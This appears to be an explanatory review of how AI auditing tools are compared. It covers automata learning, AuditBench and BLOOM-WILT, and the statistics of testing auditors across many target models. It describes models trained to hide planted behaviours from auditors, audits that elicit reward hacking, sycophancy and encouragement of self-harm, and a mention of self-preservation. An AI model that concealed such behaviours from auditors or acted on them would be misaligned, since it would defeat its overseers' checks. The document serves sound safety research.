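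| | Black-box checking | Random tester |
|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 48 of 48 | 32 of 48 |
| Found in all 50 repetitions | 48 | 17 |
| Average queries or tests, for the 32 found by both | 216 | 1,358 |
| Average inputs, for the same 32 | 1,212 | 127,137 |

The random tester reliably found violations that take only a few inputs to reach, but found deeper ones only occasionally, as the theory predicts. This is the best evidence so far that a learner can beat a random tester at finding flaws as well as at predicting behaviour.

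The size of the advantage depends heavily on the unit of comparison. Based on the averages in the table, black-box checking used 16% as many queries as the random tester used tests. But when Pellen and colleagues calculated the percentage for each violation and then averaged the results, they got 896%, which would mean about nine times as many queries as tests.

An invented example shows how both figures can be right. Suppose the random tester finds one violation in 2 tests and another in 2,700, while black-box checking needs 36 queries for the first and 400 for the second. In total, black-box checking uses 436 queries against 2,702 tests, or 16% as many. But it uses 1,800% as many for the first violation and 15% as many for the second, an average of about 907%. A few shallow violations that the random tester finds immediately can dominate the average of the percentages, while a few deep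 ones dominate the totals.

Counting inputs removes the conflict. Black-box checking used fewer inputs than the random tester for every one of the 32 violations, because its queries averaged about six inputs and the random tests about 94. Inputs are also the better unit for a chatbot, since each one is a message the auditor must pay for and wait for. If every reply took two seconds, 1,212 inputs would take about 40 minutes and 127,137 would take about 71 hours.

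The choice of violations favours black-box checking. Pellen and colleagues used only violations that black-box checking had found in fewer than a million inputs, which excluded those it tends to miss. They did this because the random tester had performed much worse in early trials, and harder violations might have widened the gap. The budget rule has a similar weakness. When black-box checking found a violation quickly, the random tester's limit was also low, so the random tester's 67% success rate partly reflects how quickly black-box checking worked. A common limit for all violations would make the results easier to interpret.

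The targets also suit an automata learner. The 30 controllers account for 182 of the 310 violations, and a program, not engineers, generated their rules.

The simulations were also much faster than real systems. Learning a model of one SSH server took two days on the real server, but takes about 40 seconds in simulation. Pellen and colleagues estimate that their six days of experiments would have taken decades on real implementations. A chatbot is also slow to query, and because its replies vary, episodes would have to be repeated.

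A monitor checked every reply against the rules as it arrived, even if the learner had sent the message only to fill in its table. For the average violation, this reduced the number of queries to 79% of what black-box checking needed without the monitor. This part of the method should transfer easily to chatbots. An auditor who uses automata learning can send every episode to the judge, though this requires more judging. With the refund bot, the monitor would report the wrongful approval as soon as M, M, R came up, before the learner had used it.

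### State machines from recorded runs

Black-box checking needs a live target that will answer thousands of queries. *Automata from Agent Traces* avoids these queries by building automata from recordings of language-model agents, so its targets are also much closer to a chatbot. It covers twelve datasets from eight kinds of work, including customer service, web browsing and programming. Building an automaton takes at most about a tenth of a second. The paper tests how well the automata predict an agent's next step and whether a run will fail.

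Next-step predictions were scored by the average uncertainty per step, in bits. A coin toss has one bit of uncertainty, and lower scores are better. Over five datasets, the machine scored 0.93, while a baseline that used only the overall frequency of each step scored 2.44.

The machine's state is the agent's last step, so its predictions should match those from a table of how often each step follows each other step. On all twelve datasets, the two differed by less than 0.001 bits. A standard statistical model that used the last seven steps did better than either, with 0.75. For this task, the automaton is a convenient way to draw the table but is no more accurate.

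RPNI, an established passive learner, scored 3.40, worse than the overall frequencies. But RPNI is designed to learn from both sequences that occur and sequences that can't, and the recordings contain only sequences that occur. As a result, it built machines with hundreds to tens of thousands of states, most of which it had seen too rarely to predict from, so beating RPNI here is weak evidence. Alergia, the algorithm in ATLAS, is a fairer comparison because it needs only sequences that occurred. Its machines reproduced new runs about equally well, with between one and six times as many states.

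The researchers also gave the machine's predictions to GPT-4.1 mini and asked it for the agent's next step. The baseline was Agent Workflow Memory, which summarises successful runs as step-by-step workflows. GPT-4.1 mini did better with the machine than with the baseline on all eight datasets, by 0.8 to 25.3 percentage points.

Some of that lead came from tuning. The researchers tried four ways of describing the machine on a retail dataset. With three of them, 49% to 52% of predictions were correct, slightly below the 52.9% for Agent Workflow Memory. With the fourth, 65.1% were correct. They used the fourth in the main comparison and kept Agent Workflow Memory in its published format. The fourth description kept its advantage on the seven datasets that weren't used to choose it, so the selection doesn't fully explain the lead. But that description consisted of next-step probabilities and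 common continuations, which a program could also count directly from the recordings. The researchers didn't test such a program, so it is unclear whether the language model benefited from the automaton or just from the counts.

The failure prediction results are AUROC scores. AUROC is the probability that a method ranks a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one, and guessing scores 0.5. The best result was 0.94, for customer service at a telecoms company. The score was 0.89 on ATBench, the only dataset with safety labels. For SWE-agent, which repairs software, the machine's features scored 0.799 and simple statistics such as run length scored 0.720. When the researchers used the same type of classifier for both and a fuller set of simple statistics, the machine's features scored 0.813 and the simple statistics scored 0.793.

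They also built a monitor that stops a run when it looks likely to fail. On SWE-agent, after seeing about a third of each run, it reached a precision of 85.9%, a recall of 95.5% and an F1 of 0.904. Flagging every run would have scored higher, with an F1 of 0.914, because 84.3% of the runs failed.

The false alarms show the problem more clearly. Out of 1,000 runs, about 843 would fail, and the monitor would flag 805 of them. At a precision of 85.9%, it would flag about 937 runs in total, so it would stop about 132 of the 157 runs that would have succeeded, or 84%. The researchers acknowledge that the high failure rate dominates F1 and point to AUROC instead. The machine's features reached an AUROC of 0.66 a quarter of the way through a run, which is better than guessing but well below the best full-run result of 0.94.

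This study has stronger baselines and more realistic targets than the others. Its lesson for chatbots is mostly that anyone who learns a machine from conversations should first test how well simpler baselines perform, such as a table of counts, the length of the conversation, and flagging every run. The learned machines may transfer less well to chatbots, because the researchers limit their method to agents that call tools through a structured interface, where a program can identify each step by the tool's name. In an ordinary conversation, someone would have to label the messages first.

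In ATLAS, where a language model does the labelling, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had a program suggest one action at a time to a small model. They also tried three other ways of passing on a machine's contents, with two small models and 60 runs for each combination.

| Help given to the small model | Successes, 8B model | Successes, 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 1 |
| Most common successful path | 1 | 7 |
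| Short strategy | 5 | 7 |
| Longer guide | 5 | 13 |
| One suggestion at a time | 17 | 23 |

The single suggestions helped most with both models. That version also guarded against repetition and dead ends, which may account for part of the gain. All four kinds of help came from the learned automaton, and they were compared only with giving no help. A frontier model that wrote advice directly from the same 20 recordings might have helped just as much.

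## Why a result from one model can mislead

In ATLAS, the most common successful path seemed to help the larger of the two small models but not the smaller one. The counts were small, so luck could explain this difference. Still, any comparison of auditors on a single target might give a different result on another target. For example, Mishra and colleagues tested every auditor in PROBE on one agent, built on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

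### The missing premise

Suppose auditor A gets a higher F1 than auditor B on one chatbot. Anyone who concludes that A is the better auditor relies on four premises:

1. A scored higher than B in the runs that the researchers carried out.
2. The difference is too large to be luck, so A would keep scoring higher on this chatbot.
3. The comparison was fair, so the difference comes from the auditors' methods and not from their budgets, hints or judges.
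4. A's advantage on this chatbot is typical of its advantage on the other targets that people want to audit.

The researchers can observe the scores directly, repeat the audits with new random seeds to rule out luck, and match the conditions to make the comparison fair. But no experiment on this chatbot alone can show that it is typical, because one target gives only one difference between A and B, which can't show how much such differences vary. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) similarly notes that researchers can't measure the noise in their results if they run each test only once.

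### Why more runs don't help

A simple model separates the two sources of error. Let d be the observed difference between A and B on one target, averaged over n runs. Then

d = a + u + e

where a is A's average advantage over all the targets of interest, u is a deviation particular to this target, and e is the run noise that remains after averaging. If u has a standard deviation of t across targets, and the difference in a single run has a standard deviation of s on any one target, then

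variance of d = t² + s²/n

More runs shrink s²/n towards zero, but they leave t² as it was.

For illustration, suppose A's average advantage is 0.05 in F1, t is 0.10, s is 0.06 and n is 20. Run noise gives the result a standard error of 0.06/√20, or 0.013, so researchers who look only at the variation between seeds will report a 95% margin of about 0.03. But the standard error is 0.10 when the result is used to estimate A's average advantage across targets. If the deviations follow a normal distribution, B is better than A on about three targets in ten.

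If many teams each picked one target at random and ran both auditors on it 20 times, about 59% would find a statistically significant advantage for A, and about 22% would find one for B. Both groups would be right about their own targets, and further runs would only make them more confident.

With m targets, the variance falls to (t² + s²/n)/m. The table shows how the standard error changes if the researchers spread 240 runs of each auditor over more targets.

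| Targets | Runs on each | Standard error of the average advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 240 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 120 | 0.071 |
| 12 | 20 | 0.029 |
| 48 | 5 | 0.015 |
| 240 | 1 | 0.008 |

Even with twelve targets, the 95% margin of error is about 0.06, larger than A's advantage of 0.05. The researchers would need about 34 targets for an 80% chance of detecting that advantage.

Both auditors should be tested on the same targets. A hard target lowers both scores, and this shared effect cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the same kind of pairing to compare models on the same questions. Pairing doesn't remove t, though, because t measures how much the difference between the auditors' scores varies from target to target.

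Large numbers of targets are easy to get only when the targets are small. The case studies in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) use 1,650 small classifiers for one audit task and 1,500 for another, but only four large language models for a third.

### How training changes the ranking of tools

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench partly to find out how much the targets matter. They started from one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and planted each of 14 behaviours in it in two ways. They trained some targets on 40,000 invented documents describing the behaviour and others on conversations demonstrating it. They then trained each target not to confess, either by ordinary fine-tuning on cleaned-up answers or by a method called KTO, which also used confessions as examples to avoid. With four combinations of training for each of the 14 behaviours, there are 56 targets.

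The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, audited every target 16 times with each of 13 tool configurations, which were ordinary chat alone and chat with one of 12 tools. The table compares chat alone with the average of five tools that read or alter the target's internals, and with the tool that had the highest success rate overall, a helper model that writes varied openings.

| How the target learned the behaviour, and how it learned to hide it | Internal tools, compared with chat alone | Varied openings |
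|---|---|---|
| Documents, ordinary fine-tuning | 6.7 points better | 86.6% success (chat alone: 40.2%) |
| Documents, KTO | 3.5 points worse | 82.6% success |
| Conversations, ordinary fine-tuning | Within 1 point | Modest gain |
| Conversations, KTO | 3.8 points worse | At most 2.1 points better |

The targets in the top and bottom rows share the same base model and the same 14 behaviours. A team with only the top-row targets would recommend the internal tools, but a team with only the bottom-row targets would find that 9 of the 12 additional tools did worse than plain chat and that none beat it by more than 2.1 points. Varied openings probably work so well on the document-trained targets because continuing a text resembles the way those targets learned the behaviour.

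The choice of behaviour can also reverse a ranking. Access to Petri's earlier conversations lowered the auditor's overall success rate, but it raised the number of successes from 17 to 41 out of 64 when the behaviour was deferring to users. When the behaviour was withholding information to protect animal welfare, the number fell from 60 to 37. Auditors that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to pursue Petri's ideas, such as self-preservation.

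One possible explanation for the effect of training on audit results is that some methods produce stronger behaviours. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested this with 61 small models in *The Model Organism Lottery*. They used seven training methods to plant three harmless behaviours, such as mentioning submarines in any military context, and adjusted the training so that models with the same behaviour showed it about equally often when triggered. Tools that read the models' internals still did much better on some of these models than on others. No training method was consistently the easiest to audit across behaviours, tools and base models.

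Their study also included a black-box check, in which a language model read samples of each target's ordinary replies and tried to name the behaviour. For most targets, these replies revealed almost nothing about the behaviour. The exceptions were models that had learned about submarines from documents. An auditor that only reads ordinary replies would therefore seem much more effective on these targets than on others that show the same behaviour just as often when triggered.

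Wang and colleagues planted biases about patients' race, gender or age in a medical setting and audited 163 versions of one model three times each. The auditor was best at identifying the race bias and worst at identifying the age bias. Three tools for examining or steering the target's internals all helped with race, but steering the target towards honesty lowered the auditor's score on age by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Auditors with only black-box access did better on targets whose written reasoning mentioned the bias (correlation 0.79).

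### Other differences between targets

Whether a very simple auditor succeeds can depend on how often the target model refuses to confess. Before AuditBench's targets were trained not to confess, the document-trained ones confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones to about 9%, according to Sheshadri and colleagues. After that training, which used KTO, the rates fell to about 2% and 1%. An auditor that just asks about hidden behaviours would be hard to beat on the document-trained targets before KTO and nearly useless on either group afterwards.

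Targets also differ in how random their replies are. *CyclicJudge* (2026) measures how much a model's score on a set of conversations varies when the model answers again. The variance was 0.27 for a Qwen model, 0.08 for a GPT model, and too small to detect for Gemini and Claude. When a reply changes, L* may add a false state, while a random tester just records another transcript. L* could therefore beat random testing on a consistent target and lose on a more variable one with the same flaw.

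A behaviour that comes from the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) may be easier to find than one that comes from training. Szablewski and colleagues also made targets that followed a written instruction to show the behaviour. The worst of these showed it in 12.5% of replies to unrelated prompts, while the trained targets averaged 0.14% and never exceeded 1.0%. Random testing would therefore look far more effective on the worst prompted target, because 50 unrelated prompts would almost certainly reveal its behaviour but would expose a trained target with the average rate only about 7% of the time.

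The target can change during the comparison. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, warn that a provider may quietly replace a model with a compressed or retrained version. If researchers run auditor A in May and auditor B in June, they may be testing them on different targets. They can reduce this risk by alternating the auditors and checking for changes throughout. Chauvin, in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs*, describes two such checks. One uses the probabilities that some providers return with each reply, and the other needs only very short prompts and one-token replies.

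Developers can also create a deviation in their own favour by tuning an auditor on the target they later use to test it. Suppose a developer tries ten versions of an auditor that are equally good on average across targets, and each version's score on this target deviates independently with a standard deviation of 0.10. The best of the ten will score about 0.15 above average on this target. The advantage will persist with new seeds, because that version does perform better on this target, but it should disappear on a new target.

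AuditBench has a mild form of this problem. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools on 12 of the 56 targets, and the published averages include those 12. Ordinary fine-tuning had taught all 12 to hide their behaviour, so some of the tools' better results on targets trained this way may come from tuning the tools to them. Baselines need the same care. *Computation, not weight access* (2026), an audit of clinical networks, reports that its scripted baselines were designed after earlier results were known, but fixed before they were run.

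### A method that wins on four models

Some advantages hold across target models. *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026) extends BLOOM, an open-source auditor. BLOOM takes a short description of a behaviour, generates scenarios where the behaviour might appear, plays the user and scores the conversations.

The extension, WILT, makes two changes. The auditor repeats each scenario several times and revises its strategy according to the earlier scores. WILT also influences the target's choice of words. For each possible next token, it calculates the probability p that the target would normally choose it, and the probability q that the target would choose it after an instruction to show the behaviour. It then scores the token by

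log p + β log q

and turns the scores into new probabilities. A token does well only if it is plausible both with and without the instruction. The strength β controls how much the instruction matters, and at β = 0 the target answers normally. WILT also excludes tokens that the target would almost never choose.

WILT needs the next-token probabilities, so it is a grey-box method and can't audit a chatbot that returns only text. This extra access also gives it an advantage over BLOOM. In the main experiment, the researchers tried to make Qwen3.5-4B encourage self-harm, and a judge rated how strongly the behaviour appeared. BLOOM reached 51.0% of the maximum rating when it kept the best of several attempts. Revising the strategy, which requires only text, raised this to 66.2%, and the full WILT method reached 100%. An auditor with only black-box access could therefore get less than a third of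 the improvement.

Skapars and Manino tested four models from different developers on eight behaviours, with 100 scenarios for each combination of model and behaviour. With the same computing time, WILT scored higher than BLOOM in 30 of the 32 combinations. This is much better evidence of a general advantage than the result on Qwen3.5-4B alone, although all four models are small, with about 3 to 4 billion parameters.

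The size of the advantage varied far more than its direction. In six combinations, the researchers counted how many ordinary replies BLOOM had to sample before its best one matched a single reply produced with the altered probabilities. The count ranged from 11 to 898, with a median of 48.5. For political bias, it was 63 on Qwen3.5-4B and 491 on Gemma-4-E4B. A study of only one combination could have reported almost any of these figures as the size of the advantage.

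WILT also needs tuning for each target. The researchers chose β separately for every model and behaviour, using 15 scenarios that weren't in the main test. The values ranged from 0 to 4. For two behaviours on Phi-4-mini, the best value was 0, so only the revised strategy could help. Reusing the same β on a new model may give worse results.

The choice of auditor can also change which target looks safest, because auditors work better on some targets than on others. BLOOM scored Qwen3.5-4B as more than 30 points safer than Llama-3.2-3B on three behaviours, but WILT found the two equally unsafe. *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) found a similar problem when it applied ten bias audits to ten frontier models. The audits all detected bias but differed on which model was worst.

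### An effect that changes direction

In an October 2026 study, Slater and colleagues gave some of Petri's auditors a real codebase to draw on when inventing a coding scenario, and the effect depended on the target. The codebase lowered the average reward-hacking score from 4.8 to 1.3 when Grok 4.5 audited itself, and from 3.9 to 1.8 when it audited DeepSeek V4 Flash. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor, both targets scored about 1.7 without the codebase on a scale that starts at 1, so the codebase could lower their scores only slightly.

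The results were less consistent for sycophancy, which here means supporting a bad code change under pressure from the user. Each average in the table comes from 20 audits.

| Auditor | Target | Score without codebase | Score with codebase | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5.70 | 4.10 | −1.60 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 7.40 | 6.50 | −0.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 3.35 | 5.00 | +1.65 |
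| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 2.35 | 2.80 | +0.45 |

The codebase lowered scores with both auditors when the target was DeepSeek V4 Flash and raised them when the target was Grok 4.5. The changes with Grok 4.5 as the auditor are small enough to be due to chance, but the two with GPT-5.6 Sol are clearer and go in opposite directions. Researchers who had used only one target would have reported that a codebase makes an auditor better or worse at bringing out sycophancy, depending on which target they chose. The average change over all four pairings is −0.10, which is close to zero.

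These results allow a rough estimate of t. The four changes have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. Judging from the published intervals, run noise alone would produce about 0.7. The variances add, so t is about √(1.4² − 0.7²), or 1.2 points. Four pairings of the same two auditors and two targets can't give a precise figure, but the spread between pairings appears larger than the noise that remains after 20 runs. Increasing the runs to 200 would make each row more precise but wouldn't remove the differences between rows.

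### What counts as an independent case

Twenty runs on one target are not twenty independent cases, because they all share that target's deviation. The loss of information depends on the share of the variance that lies between targets:

ρ = t² / (t² + s²)

In the invented example, ρ is 0.74, so the 20 runs on one target give as precise an estimate of A's average advantage as 1.3 runs on separate targets would. More runs on the same target can't raise that equivalent number above 1/ρ, or 1.36.

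Studies of other kinds of test have found similarly high shares. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports values of ρ from 0.59 to 0.95 for repeated runs on a coding benchmark, where the cases are problems instead of targets. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) is about audits of which brands language models recommend. In one dataset, 83.8% of the variance lay between combinations of model and question. The other 16.2% lay between repeated runs and is the only part that repetition can reduce.

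Treating related results as independent makes a study look more certain than it is. *DepthBenchCAD* (2026) examines audits of AI-generated programs. Its confidence intervals contained the right value 91.8% of the time when the analysis treated every program as independent, and 95.3% of the time when it accounted for how the results were grouped. Inspecting each program more thoroughly couldn't make up for having fewer independent programs.

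An invented comparison shows how large the error can be. Each auditor runs 20 times on each of six targets, with the same run noise as before.

| Target | F1 of A | F1 of B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.63 | +0.18 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.63 | +0.11 |
| 3 | 0.69 | 0.62 | +0.07 |
| 4 | 0.58 | 0.56 | +0.02 |
| 5 | 0.66 | 0.70 | −0.04 |
| 6 | 0.52 | 0.62 | −0.10 |
| **Average** | **0.67** | **0.63** | **+0.04** |

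If the researchers treat the 120 pairs of runs as independent, they get an advantage of 0.04 ± 0.02 for A, which looks convincing. If they treat each of the six targets as one case, they get 0.04 ± 0.11, so B could easily be better on average. The difference on a seventh target is even more uncertain, with a 95% range of 0.04 ± 0.28, because that target will have its own deviation from the average.

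Whether to count runs, targets, behaviours or base models as the sample depends on the claim. AuditBench has 896 runs per tool configuration, but they cover 56 targets, 14 behaviours and a single base model. It provides good evidence about how tools perform across ways of training Llama 3.3 70B, but much less about other models, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. Wang and colleagues' 489 audits cover 163 targets but only three biases and one base model. In Liu and Yang's clinical audit, repeated runs always agreed, so 72 runs gave little more information than 24 would have.

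The strength of the evidence in Skapars and Manino's study depends heavily on whether we count combinations of model and behaviour or only models. If WILT and BLOOM were equally good and the 32 combinations were independent, WILT would win at least 30 of them about once in eight million tries. But the combinations involve only four models. WILT won on at least six of the eight behaviours for each model, and all four models would favour it by chance one time in 16. The strength of the evidence that WILT would also do better on other models probably lies between these two figures, because the behaviours also provide some variety.

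A report comparing two auditors should therefore include a table like the one above, with a row for each target showing both auditors' scores and the number of runs. It should also give the standard deviation of the differences and an interval that treats targets as the cases. An average alone would hide A's losses on two of the six targets. If B wins mainly on targets with long system prompts, for example, readers with such targets can choose B.

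Two or three targets are too few for a useful estimate of the spread, but their separate results are still informative. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends showing how the result changes with choices such as the model, temperature and scoring method, because repeating the same design can't average out their effects.

### When one target is enough

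Testing one model is enough to prove that an effect is possible. If L* finds a flaw in one chatbot that random testing with the same budget reliably misses, then L* can add something to random testing. Similarly, one model on which method B clearly beats method A disproves the claim that A always beats B. Neither result shows how often the same thing happens on other models.

Researchers can sometimes extend a result beyond one target if they know the mechanism behind it. For example, random testing takes longer to find the refund bot's flaw if the bot requires four claims instead of two, and the same mathematics applies to any bot with the same structure. This supports treating the refund bot as typical, but the researchers still have to show that other targets share its structure.

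One target is also enough when the question is about that target. A company choosing an auditor for its own chatbot needs to know a + u, A's advantage on that chatbot, rather than A's average advantage over all chatbots. The target's deviation is therefore part of what the company is estimating, not an error. With the invented values, 20 runs give an estimate of that advantage with a standard error of 0.013. The company should repeat the comparison after a major update, because the new version may have a different deviation.

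*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes an audit of this kind on a language-model pipeline that extracts information about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The pipeline agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. An adaptive auditor learned to focus on the weak categories and needed fewer samples than every other method except one that was given the weak categories in advance.

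A hospital that uses this pipeline needs to know how it will perform on new notes, so the cases to count are notes. Whether the same auditor would do as well on another pipeline doesn't matter to the hospital. The study's 2,268 comparisons come from only 81 notes, each checked for all 28 categories. If some notes are harder than others across the categories, the hospital has much less evidence about future notes than 2,268 independent comparisons would provide.
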